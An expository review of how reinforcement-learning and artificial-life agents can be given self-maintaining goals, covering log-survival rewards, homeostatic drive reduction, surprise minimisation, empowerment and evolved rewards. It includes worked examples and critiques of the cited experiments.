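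$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\log P(\text{survive}\mid\tau)\big]\;\le\;\log \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[P(\text{survive}\mid\tau)\big]=\log P(\text{survive}\mid\pi).$$

The expected total reward is therefore a lower bound on the log of the chance of survival. If a policy's expected total reward is −0.1, its chance of surviving is at least $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. A higher expected total reward raises this minimum.

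Yoshida's longer derivation of the bound also gives the size of the gap. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of sequences the policy produces and the distribution of sequences that survivors go through. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If every sequence is equally dangerous, the two distributions are the same and the gap is zero.

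When luck matters a lot, maximizing the bound can make the agent less likely to survive. Suppose one policy gives the agent equal odds of reaching a place where it is certain to survive or one where its chance is 1%. It survives 50.5% of the time, but its expected reward is −2.3, the average of 0 and −4.6. A second policy always gives it a 30% chance of survival, for a reward of −1.2. The agent learns the second policy, although it would survive more often with the first. Over ten independent steps like this, it would be about 180 times as likely to survive with the first policy.

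A designer could avoid the error by giving the agent one point at the end of the run if it was still alive. The expected reward would then equal the chance of survival. But the agent would have to work out which of its earlier steps had been dangerous, whereas the log reward marks each dangerous step as it happens.

Log-survival rewards are also never positive, and Martin and colleagues' agent seeks death when its rewards are in that range. Yoshida's derivation avoids the problem by adding up the penalties over a fixed number of steps, as if the agent carried on after dying. The problem can return in a program that stops counting at death. Suppose an agent faces a step it has a 1% chance of surviving, and it could first eat something with an 80% chance of killing it. Eating would lower its overall chance of survival from 1% to 0.2%. If both penalties count in full, eating lowers the total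 from −4.6 to −6.2, so the agent refuses. If counting stops at death, the second penalty applies only in the 20% of cases where the agent survives eating, so the expected total is −2.5 and the agent eats.

Yoshida tested the reward on the forager described earlier. The log of its survival curve is $-(E-60)^2/1000$, where $E$ is the battery level, so the reward is 0 at 60, −0.1 at 50 and −1.6 at 20. Eating the harmful object lowers the reward by another 0.69. The forager never received a positive reward for food. It learned with Sarsa(λ), which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation and corrects them after every step. The forager could see its battery level only as one of 20 bands, and on 1% of steps it acted at random.

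Each episode began with the battery at 60 and ended when the forager died. After every 1,000 episodes, Yoshida froze the table and ran 1,000 test episodes. A forager that always acted at random had a median lifetime of less than 25 steps. The trained forager's median lifetime grew with training, its battery stayed near 60, and the median number of harmful objects it ate was zero.

The experiment shows that an agent in a very small world can learn to regulate a battery from this reward alone. It compared the agent only with random behaviour, so it doesn't show that this reward works better than a reward of one point per step. The forager also discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, while the bound applies to an undiscounted total, so the proof doesn't strictly cover what the forager learned to maximise. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) later used rewards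 of the same kind in environments with visual input, and the agents again learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their essential variables stable.

### Reward for relieving a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body instead of from the chance of death. Every regulated quantity has a set point, its ideal value. The drive $D$ measures how far the body's present state $h$ is from the set points $h^*$:

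$$D(h)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}.$$

The constants $m$ and $n$ control the shape of the function. The reward for a step is the fall in the drive:

$$r_t=D(h_t)-D(h_{t+1}).$$

A robot whose only need is battery charge, with a set point of 60, has a drive equal to the square of its charge's distance from 60 when $n=4$ and $m=2$. Charging by 5 points earns the robot a reward of 75 if it starts at 50 and 275 if it starts at 30. If it starts at 60, it loses 25 because it overshoots the set point.

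A second need changes these figures. If the robot's charge is at 50 and it is also 20 units short of water, the same charge earns it a reward of only 11.5. The robot also avoids gambles. When its charge is at 40, a guaranteed gain of 5 points earns it 175, but an even chance of gaining 10 points or none earns it only 150 on average.

Keramati and Gutkin show that these effects follow whenever $n>m>1$ and the animal is below its set points, and they match the effects to known behaviour. For example, rats work harder for food when they are hungrier or the portion is larger, and an animal short of calcium has less appetite for phosphorus.

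The forager's reward is closely related. The negative log of its survival curve is the squared distance from 60, divided by 1,000, so it is also a drive with a set point of 60. Yoshida's agent is penalized for the drive on every step, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's is rewarded when the drive falls and penalized when it rises.

### Why the agent has to discount

Without discounting, the changes cancel. Over $T$ steps the total reward is

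$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\dots+(D_{T-1}-D_T)=D_0-D_T.$$

The total reward is a telescoping sum, so it depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. A robot that starts with its battery at 60, lets it run almost flat and then recharges to 60 gets the same total reward as one that stays at 60 throughout.

Discounting prevents the cancellation. Each intermediate drive appears twice, once as a loss and again a step later as a gain that counts for slightly less. For a path that ends at the set point, this leaves

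$$\sum_t \gamma^t (D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t D_{t+1}.$$

Because the starting drive $D_0$ is fixed and $1-\gamma$ is positive, the path with the most discounted reward is the one with the smallest discounted sum of deviations. This is how Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective. The table compares two paths that both start with a drive of 10 and end at the set point.

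| Drive at each step | Rewards | Undiscounted total | Total at $\gamma=0.9$ | Discounted deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10, 20, 10, 0 | −10, 10, 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 29 |

*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) uses integration by parts to derive the same equivalence for an agent that acts in continuous time.

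Keramati and Gutkin also use this to explain why animals discount future rewards. They argue that an animal that didn't would have no reason to take the shortest way back to its set point. They compare it to a walker who wants to stay low on a hill between a drop-off point and a pick-up point. If the walker weights every moment equally, they say, the summed height depends only on the two end points. But that is true of the sum of the climbs and descents, not of the summed height. A walker who spends an hour in the valley has a lower summed height than one who spends it on the ridge, with or without discounting. An animal penalized directly for its drive could therefore stay near its set point without discounting, so the argument explains discounting only for animals whose reward is the change in drive.

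The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues connects the theory to reward shaping, in which a designer adds a bonus for progress that leaves the best policy unchanged. The connection becomes visible if we split the reward in two:

$$D_t-D_{t+1}=-(1-\gamma)D_{t+1}+(D_t-\gamma D_{t+1}).$$

The first part is a small penalty for being away from the set point, and it disappears when $\gamma$ is 1. Over a long life, the discounted sum of the second part is $D_0$ whatever the agent does, so it can't affect which policy is best. It still helps in practice, because the agent finds out immediately whether a step took it in the right direction. Yoshida had remarked in 2016 that a log-survival reward might not be the fastest to learn from. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several reward definitions and found that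 the difference in drive performed best.

Drive reduction shares a weakness with the other rewards in that it doesn't penalize death itself. An agent at its set point has a drive of zero, so by the formula above its total future reward can't be positive. In ordinary life, the battery runs down a little and the agent recharges it, which gives a total slightly below zero. A sudden death that left the drive no time to rise would give a total of exactly zero, which is marginally better.

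Starvation is different, because the drive keeps rising until the battery is empty. With the squared drive, a robot whose battery drains from 60 to zero loses up to 3,600 points. A designer can extend this penalty to sudden death by treating a wrecked robot as one whose battery is stuck at zero.

### What agents have learned from their needs

An agent that learns from drive reduction can act before a deviation occurs, whereas a thermostat corrects it afterwards. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an experiment in which rats received a daily injection of ethanol, always after the same cue. Ethanol lowers body temperature, and the drop was marked on the first day but had faded by the eighth. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance.

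The simulated agent could respond to the cue by warming itself or doing nothing. Its reward for each choice was the discounted drive reduction over the next 24 hours. Warming moved its temperature away from the set point for a while but reduced the larger deviation that followed, and over many trials the agent learned to choose warming. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues describe fever similarly, as a deviation in temperature that helps the body control an infection.

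Another simulation addressed the problem that an animal can't learn that a state is fatal by visiting it. The agent started 30 units from its set point and moved one unit up or down on each step, knowing nothing at first about either direction. A random walker rarely goes far without turning back, because the chance of ten moves in a row in a given direction is about one in a thousand. Each time the agent returned to a place, it had already been punished for moving outwards from there. In a million steps it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units.

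Keramati and Gutkin report that agents that did not discount future rewards also stayed within bounds, so the caution must come partly from how the agents explore and not only from the equivalence they prove. The caution also depends on danger increasing gradually, because an agent that could walk off a cliff from a comfortable state would get no warning.

A reviewer for eLife, which published the theory, objected that people become obese and take drugs, neither of which keeps the body stable. The paper answers that an animal judges food by taste and smell before its body has absorbed any, and that maximising reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable only while those estimates are right on average. An animal whose drive signals are wrong can therefore maximise its reward while damaging its body.

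These simulations involved a few actions and one or two internal quantities. Later researchers gave the same reward to neural networks that control simulated bodies. The 2021 study by Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues found that adaptive behaviour emerged from low-level motor control when the agent optimised homeostasis directly. Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, worked on extending the method to high-dimensional input and continuous movement. The agent in such a simulation isn't rewarded for moving, but it has to learn to move its whole body to reach food and restore its energy. The 2025 review adds that agents have since learned from several kinds of sensory input at once, including images, and that the method has worked on a real robot. It also cites work by Dulberg and colleagues in which separate learners,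 one for each need, compete to choose the next action. This design coped better with complex environments.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested whether agents with needs of their own would share food. In the simplest experiment, two agents each have either high or low energy. On each step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it is fed. One agent, the Possessor, has all the food and chooses on each step whether to eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner. A run ends when either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps. The researchers repeated each condition 20 times.

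A Possessor rewarded only for its own energy rarely passed food, and its runs stayed short throughout training, whether or not it could observe the Partner's energy. Runs became long only when the researchers added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own, so that relieving the Partner's hunger also rewarded the Possessor. With this shared drive, a Possessor that couldn't observe the Partner's energy passed food often, in case the Partner was low. One that could observe it passed food mainly when the Partner was low.

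In the first condition, the Possessor also shortened its own run by letting the Partner starve. It kept its own energy high until the end, and its reward included nothing for making the run last. A reward of one point per step would have given it a selfish reason to share, because it could collect points only while the Partner was also fed. Ending a simulated run isn't quite the same as death, but the result illustrates that keeping a drive low and lasting a long time are different goals.

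### A classifier with something at stake

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) objected in *Need is All You Need* that earlier designers had picked an arbitrary quantity, labelled it "homeostatic" and told the system to keep it in range, even though nothing in the system's operation depended on it. They wanted a network whose mistakes would affect its ability to think.

The network classified images of handwritten digits, and the quantity at stake was its own learning rate, the size of the adjustments it makes as it learns. Digits 0 to 4 lowered the learning rate and digits 5 to 9 raised it, each time by a tenth of its starting value. At regular intervals, for example every 100 images, the network could accept or reject the current digit's effect. It decided by running two simulations of itself on the images it had just seen, one with the changed learning rate and one without, and accepted the change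 if it made the classifications more accurate.

The researchers then repeatedly picked two digits at random and swapped their labels, so that, for example, every picture of a 0 was labelled "nine" and every picture of a 9 "zero". They ran 20 copies of each type of network. An ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better with no swaps, and up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the ordinary network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the network with needs continued to improve. When periods of rapid swapping alternated with calm ones, the network with needs raised its learning rate in the rapid periods but mostly failed to lower it again afterwards.

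Man and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability can help a learner, but the experiment doesn't isolate vulnerability. A network that can test a higher learning rate on recent images, and keep it if it works, should do well when labels change quickly, whether or not the digits affect the network itself. The researchers compared their network with ones whose learning rate was fixed or varied at random. They didn't compare it with a network that could use the same test without being vulnerable, or with one trained using Adam, a standard method that adapts the size of its adjustments.

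In the published pseudocode, the learning rate changes according to the digit the network predicts. If the network classifies a 3 as an 8, the learning rate changes as it would for an 8, so the error doesn't cause the harm it is supposed to cause in this design. Testing each change also requires the correct labels, which the researchers supply. The network is therefore improving its accuracy on a task the researchers set, and nothing in the experiment can kill it.

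### What the designer still has to supply

Even the simplest of these rewards requires the designer to decide when the agent counts as alive, how steeply it discounts future rewards and what reward it gets for dying. The log-survival reward also needs a complete survival curve. Yoshida assumes that the agent or its body already knows the curve, and suggests that evolution might provide it. If the designer gets the curve wrong, the agent will regulate itself to the wrong level. Suppose the forager's real curve were centred on 80 but the designer's curve were centred on 60. A forager that learned its task perfectly would hold its battery at 60, where it would have a 67% chance of surviving each step and less than a 2% chance of surviving ten.

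Drive reduction replaces the survival curve with a list of needs, a set point for each and a formula for combining them. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and the constants $m$ and $n$ as tuned by evolution in animals, but in a simulation people choose them. For one of their larger environments, Yoshida and Man made energy the only need, with a set point of 0. They set the energy lost per step to 0.003 and the energy in a meal to 0.1, ended the run if either agent's energy left the range from −1 to 1, and multiplied every reward by 100. They also gave the Partner's drive a weight of one half, and without that weight the agents didn't share.

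A need the designer leaves off the list produces no drive. A robot with a set point for battery charge but none for motor temperature is not punished as its motor heats up. Unless the heat also drains the battery, its rewards give it no reason to slow down before the motor fails.

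## Can an agent keep itself going without being told what its needs are?

Researchers have proposed two general measures that might spare a designer from listing an agent's needs. One is surprise, which an agent keeps low by staying in situations it can predict. The other is empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can change what it later senses. An agent could compute either of them without being told that it needs to keep its battery charged.

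### Staying in familiar states

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts his free-energy principle from the observation that a living thing stays in a small set of states typical of its kind. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (Lundh, 2026), a review of a book Friston wrote with two colleagues, quotes the book's example of a fish, which has to stay in water.

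Here, the surprise of an observation $o$ is the information-theoretic quantity $-\log p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability that the agent's model assigns to it. If a fish's model assigns a probability of 99.9% to being in water and 0.1% to being on land, water has a surprise of 0.001 and land has a surprise of 6.9. A fish that keeps its average surprise low therefore stays in water.

Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, says that an agent can't compute its surprise but can compute its free energy, which is never smaller:

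$$F=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big]-\log p(o).$$

Here $q(s)$ is the agent's current guess about the hidden state of the world, and the first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that guess and the best one its model allows. Perception lowers free energy by improving the guess, but it doesn't change the surprise. To do that, the agent has to act and observe something else, as a fish on land does by getting back into the water.

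Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turned the idea into a reward. Their agent normally starts each episode with no expectations. After every step, the program fits a simple probability model to the states the agent has visited so far in that episode. The reward for the next state $s_t$ is its log-probability under that model, whose parameters are $\theta_{t-1}$:

$$r_t=\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t).$$

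In the Tetris experiment, for example, the model records how often each square of the board has been full. If a square has been full on 10% of earlier steps, it adds −0.1 to the reward when it is empty and −2.3 when it is full. A board that keeps filling up stays unfamiliar, so the agent earns more reward by clearing rows. The policy also receives the model's parameters, because the reward for a given board changes as the record grows.

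The researchers chose environments where disruptions happen even if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, the trained agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained with an explicit penalty for losing. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, and to stay on a pedestal despite being pushed and having boxes thrown at it. Agents rewarded for novelty piled up Tetris blocks in ever more varied patterns and jumped off the cliff.

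Other tasks required an added bonus for novelty. On a treadmill, the humanoid learned to jump forward without the bonus but walked well only with it. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent needed a bonus for visiting new places. It then learned to search for doors, whose positions changed every episode, accepting more surprise early on to reach a safe room where its experience was predictable.

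Berseth and colleagues also found that the reward could speed up learning when they added it to a task reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) also combined the two, giving the surprise term a weight of about 0.12, and energy use in its simulation became steadier. People still wrote the main reward in both cases.

### Familiar is not the same as safe

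During training in Doom, the agents learned to die as soon as possible, because a new episode returned them to a familiar starting state. The researchers had to make them invulnerable. In Tetris, agents could end the game early by stacking pieces in a single tower, so the researchers cleared the board after a loss and continued the episode with the same record. The good results in these games therefore depend on what a designer decided should happen at death.

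The humanoid avoids the cliff because a fall produces irregular, unpredictable positions. But suppose a robot's battery ran out and its sensors read zero from then on. If the program kept counting, those readings would be surprising at first but eventually as predictable as any could be.

Rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise can also keep it in danger. Yoshida's simulated forager is safest with its battery at 60 and in great danger at 20. If a surprise-minimising forager had somehow spent most of its time near 20, its model would be centred there, and charging to 60 would lower its immediate reward. Berseth and colleagues used the same effect to make an agent imitate examples. They put a checkerboard pattern into the agent's record before a game of Tetris, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble the pattern.

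### The dark room

If nothing disrupts the environment, an agent can keep its surprise low by doing nothing. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the resulting objection to Friston's principle, which is that animals that minimise surprise should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. An animal that did so would starve.

The paper is a conversation between Friston, the information theorist Chris Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark. Friston replies that surprise depends on the animal's model as well as on its sensations. A dark room has low entropy because the sensations in it hardly vary, but an animal that expects light will find it surprising. If its model gives light a probability of 95%, each moment in the dark has a surprise of 3.0, compared with 0.05 in the light. Cave animals have evolved to expect darkness, so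 they can stay in the dark.

This answers the objection for an animal with suitable expectations. But on its own it only moves the animal from a dark room to a bright one, because under this simple model the animal does best by sitting in constant light. The model must also make sitting still improbable. Friston says evolved models do this because they come from a changing world, and so make it probable that an animal will wander through different states. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* therefore treats why animals leave the dark room and why they explore as separate questions.

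The reply doesn't work for SMiRL, whose agent has no built-in expectations. If the agent were left in a dark room from the start of an episode, it would learn to expect darkness.

Thornton mainly objects that a principle compatible with any expectations explains very little. He imagines four camera robots at a football match, each minimising surprise under a different model. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. Another does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the last recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees.

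Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy, and that each environment has one optimal inhabitant. Clark objects that someone must first specify the robots' job and the period over which to average free energy. He also points out that many species live successfully in the same wood. Clark's objection seems right, at least for an engineer, who can't find the best robot for a football ground until she decides what the robot is for.

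### How the needs come back

According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, an animal's prior beliefs can include an innate aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration. In the book that Lundh reviews, the model must specify "the preferred conditions for the agent's existence". *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* describes agents with and without such preferences. Without them, minimising free energy only fits the agent's beliefs to the world. The paper's solution to the dark-room problem relies on adding these preferences.

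These expectations can do exactly the same work as a list of needs. Suppose a designer gives the forager a fixed expectation about its battery level $E$, in the form of a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a variance of 500. The log-probability of its battery level is then

$$\log p(E)=-\frac{(E-60)^2}{1000}-4.0.$$

This is the reward that Yoshida wrote for the forager's battery, apart from the constant, which matters only if the program stops counting at death. A second need, such as water, would require a second expectation with its own mean and variance. Berseth and colleagues similarly observe that many other learning methods that draw on Friston's work encode the task reward as a prior.

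The reply to the dark-room objection therefore depends on the agent already having needs. In an animal, evolution could have supplied them, so nobody has to write them down. Friston accepts a similar limit when he calls the principle "not a mechanism or magic recipe for life" but a characterisation of living systems that exist. An engineer who wants a robot to keep itself going still has to choose its expectations or set up a selection process that produces them.

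The framework has an advantage over a list of needs because it treats seeking information and meeting needs as parts of one calculation. Lundh quotes Friston's remark that a person who enters a dark room would first turn on the lights, since that resolves uncertainty. But *The Problems with Prediction* points out that describing needs as expectations makes it hard to distinguish what is probable for an agent from what is valuable to it. A starving animal may have good reason to predict that it will stay hungry, yet it must keep "expecting" food for the expectation to make it search.

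### Counting what an agent can do

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings. Channel capacity is the greatest amount of information that a sender can reliably get through a channel. Here the agent's actions are the message, and what it senses afterwards is what arrives. For a single action $A$ taken in state $s$, leading to a next state $S'$,

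$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a\mid s)}\big[H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)\big].$$

The first entropy $H$ is high if the agent could end up in many different states. The second is high if the result of each action is unpredictable. An agent therefore has high empowerment if it can choose reliably between many outcomes. In a world without chance, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach.

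The maximum matters when several actions do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent chose evenly among them, its actions would carry almost no information about the outcome. Empowerment is instead calculated from the most informative mix of actions, in which the agent picks the one action that has a different effect half the time. The result is 1 bit, which reflects the agent's two real choices. This mix is only used to score the state, and the agent doesn't have to act that way.

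Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a grid world where an agent can move up, down, left or right. From the central cell it can reach four cells in one move, so its empowerment is 2 bits. The table extends this example to a larger grid, other positions and two moves. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. One side of the ledge is a fatal drop, and all fatal falls count as the same outcome.

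| Position | Outcomes after one move | Empowerment | Outcomes after two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 4 | 2 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner between two walls | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Ledge | 4 | 2 bits | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| Wrecked | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

*Efficient Empowerment* (2015) says that empowerment is zero when all of an agent's actions lead to the same state, as they do once the agent is wrecked. The agent doesn't need to be told that falling is bad if it can predict that its actions will have no effect afterwards. Empowerment is also never negative when computed exactly, so an agent rewarded with it can't gain by dying. If its only sensor is a camera, the agent also has a reason to leave a dark room, because nothing it does there changes what it sees.

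But empowerment doesn't measure safety. With one move, the ledge scores as well as the open floor, because being wrecked counts as one more outcome the agent can bring about. With two moves, the ledge loses some value, since the agent can do nothing after a fall, but it still scores higher than the safe corner. A robot locked in a clamp scores zero, just like a wrecked one, even if the clamp is holding it at its charger.

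The number of steps the agent looks ahead also matters. If a robot works normally until its battery is flat and uses one point of charge per step, a ten-step measure gives the same value for 100 points of charge as for 50. Longer measures take a lot of computation, because an agent with four moves has over a million possible sequences of ten. Shorter ones can be zero even when the agent has control. Belikov describes an environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and the final reading depends on whether the two choices differ. One-step empowerment is zero throughout, while two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

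The designer also decides which part of the future counts toward empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls this choice the sensor. If the sensor registers only a robot's position, a hot motor won't change the robot's empowerment until the heat affects how the robot moves.

### Limited energy

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a proxy for being in a favourable situation. Belikov lists several ways in which the proxy can fail. An agent may spend all its time with a controllable toy, such as a switch with many settings. If one action can turn a dial to any of 1,024 positions, standing next to the dial gives the agent 10 bits of empowerment, five times as much as standing on the open floor. An agent with a notebook may fill it with random symbols. Two agents may exchange meaningless messages for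 as long as each can predict how the other will reply.

Belikov thinks a better reward probably can't solve this problem, and proposes changing the environment instead. Every action would use up energy, and low energy would make the agent's movements weaker and less predictable. If the agent chooses action $a$ at energy level $e$, its body would carry out

$$a_{\text{effective}}=m(e)\,a+\sigma(e)\,\epsilon,$$

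where $m(e)$ shrinks the action as energy falls, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma(e)$ makes the noise larger. Food would restore energy but earn no reward. An agent that valued control would then have a reason to eat, because hunger would reduce its control.

Suppose a robot collects 10 bits per step at the dial, a charge lasts 60 steps, and a round trip to the charger takes 10 steps, each yielding 2 bits. At a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the dial until the battery dies is worth about 450 bits, while leaving to recharge after every 50 steps there is worth about 900. The robot would keep itself charged, but only as an instrumental goal, because charging gives it more time at the dial.

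The designer no longer specifies hunger in the reward but still builds it into the body. Man and colleagues had asked for something similar, a quantity that affects how the system works, though whether such a quantity would be the agent's own need is a separate question. In a real robot, physics may supply part of the link between the quantity and how the robot works, for example if the motors weaken as the voltage drops.

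Belikov's paper is a research agenda and reports no results from this environment. The proposed test is a predator–prey world in which researchers would measure the agents' energy levels, how long they spend on toys and how hungry they are when they start to hunt. Belikov also plans a version in which low energy has no effect on movement, and one with stationary food instead of prey. These comparisons are needed because an agent might follow its prey for reasons unrelated to energy.

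## What does selection produce when nobody writes the reward?

A designer can also avoid specifying an agent's needs by building a simulated world in which agents live, copy themselves and die, and seeing which kinds remain. The population changes as the replicator equation describes, although nobody scores the agents. Researchers have run such worlds for more than thirty years, and the populations have evolved many ways to persist. But the researchers still had to decide what counts as food, what kills and when a copy appears, and those decisions helped determine which behaviour was favoured, as a reward would.

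### Programs that compete for memory

An influential early example is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Its organisms are short computer programs, and each inherits its instructions from its parent. Ray wrote the first one by hand, an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. He put it into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, where the programs take turns on the processor and copying introduces random errors.

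When the memory is about 80% full, a routine that Ray named the reaper starts deleting programs, always from the head of a queue. New programs join at the back, and a program that makes errors moves forward, so the reaper tends to delete old and faulty programs first.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. One kind could arise from a single flipped bit, which made a program miscalculate its own length as 45 instructions. Its offspring received only those first 45 instructions, which didn't include the copying routine. Tierra lets programs run one another's instructions, though not overwrite them, so the offspring could use a neighbour's copying routine. Ray describes this parasite as a better competitor than its host, but it can't reproduce alone. When he put it in a memory with the original program, their populations rose and fell in a cycle and both persisted.

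Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, captured the parasites' processor time. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, control never returned to the parasite, and its processor made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Some of the remaining programs, which were closely related, evolved so that they could reproduce only in groups, and cheaters then evolved that exploited these groups.

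A designer could hardly have written a fixed score that accounted for this, because a parasite's fitness is zero when it is alone in memory and high when it is among suitable hosts. Ray argued that freely evolving programs would find ways to exploit one another that people would never think of, and that these would lead to standards of fitness that people would never think of either.

Ray still fixed much of Tierra himself. He designed its machine language, because almost any random change to an ordinary machine-code program breaks it. He chose the mutation rates and decided how processor time depends on a program's length. Giving every program equal time favours short ones, while giving time that grows faster than length favours long ones. He also added a "reaper" to kill programs. "Without the reaper, the creatures would live forever," he told the University of Delaware's *Messenger*, and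 there would be no room for new ones.

A Tierran program can't learn. Ackley and Littman (1992) asked in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Their agents inherited a way of evaluating situations and learned from those evaluations during their lives. Populations that could both learn and evolve lasted until the end of the simulation more often than populations that could do only one.

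This kind of learning is only as good as the evaluation that guides it. Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that an animal's inherited evaluation of its actions has to reflect how those actions affect its reproduction, as pain often does. They conclude that the evaluation must evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

### Games with death instead of a score

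In *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) again left out learning and tested evolution on harder tasks. They turned Atari games and simulated robot tasks into worlds where an organism either lives or dies. Each organism was a small neural network that inherited its parent's connection strengths, with random changes. The organisms lived in a row of cells. On every time step, each had a fixed chance of trying to put a copy into a neighbouring cell, and the attempt failed if that cell was full.

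In the simplest task, an organism had to balance a pole on a moving cart and died if the pole tipped too far. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 steps on average. Some time after the 300th, an organism appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled the row. Deaths then stopped, and because a copy needs an empty cell, births and evolution must have stopped too.

The other tasks had less obvious solutions.

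| Task | What ends an organism's life | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The opponent scores a point | Holding the paddle where the opponent always returns the ball, so the rally never ends |
| Space Invaders | The aliens win, or the last alien dies | Shooting every alien except one and dodging its fire |
| Boxing, first version | The opponent takes the lead, or the match ends | Staying ahead without reaching 100 points, until the two minutes run out |
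| Boxing, second version | The opponent lands one punch, or the match ends | Standing in a corner and punching, which makes the opponent keep backing away |
| Robot arm | Energy runs out; touching a target restores it | Spinning the arm so that it sweeps over every possible target |

In the first version of boxing, organisms that beat the opponent quickly spread early on. Slower fighters later replaced them, because reaching 100 points ended both the match and the winner's life.

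Schmidgall and Hays say these organisms evolved "without any notion of reward or objectives". The organisms have no such notion, but the birth rule is close to a score. If an organism has a 1% chance per step of trying to copy itself, one that lives for 100 steps makes one attempt on average, and one that lives for 1,500 steps makes 15. An engineer who gave organisms one point per step alive and copied them in proportion to their points would favour the same ones, apart from the effects of crowding.

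When the researchers wanted an organism to do more than survive, they made its energy depend on the task. Organisms in Pong that had to score regularly to stay alive found a position from which they sometimes scored and never lost a point. In BattleZone, a tank game, organisms that didn't need to eat avoided the other tanks and drove around aimlessly. Once destroying tanks gave them energy, they destroyed a median of 102 over their five lives. The spinning robot arm went back to slow, precise reaching when movement used energy. In each case, the energy rule restores much of what the original game or task rewarded.

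The method sometimes failed. In a walking task where chance affected the movements, a lucky or unlucky run was a poor measure of how good a network was, and populations kept crashing, occasionally to extinction. The researchers stabilised the populations by letting only 10% of copies mutate and by allowing copies into any cell in the row.

### An inherited taste for food

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) describes agents that learn, reproduce and die, with an inherited reward simple enough to interpret. An agent's reward spread if the agent had children, whereas earlier researchers had searched for good rewards using a score they set themselves.

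The agents are discs that move around a flat world and eat food by touching it with their front. Each newborn starts with a random neural network and learns by reinforcement learning. It inherits some of its parent's energy and two numbers, $w_{\text{food}}$ and $w_{\text{move}}$, which set its reward on each step:

$$r=w_{\text{food}}\,n+0.01\,w_{\text{move}}\,|a|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of food items the agent has just eaten and $|a|$ is the strength of its movement. The two weights start close to zero, change at random with each birth and can range from −10 to 10. Food adds energy, while living and moving use it. An agent with little energy is more likely to die and less likely to have a child, and the risk of death also rises with age. Neither energy nor death appears in the reward, so a starving agent whose food weight is zero gets no reward for eating.

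Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. In every run, the food weight became positive in nearly all agents and was usually above 4. Random mutation without selection did not produce this pattern, so the liking for food had evolved from the rules for birth and death.

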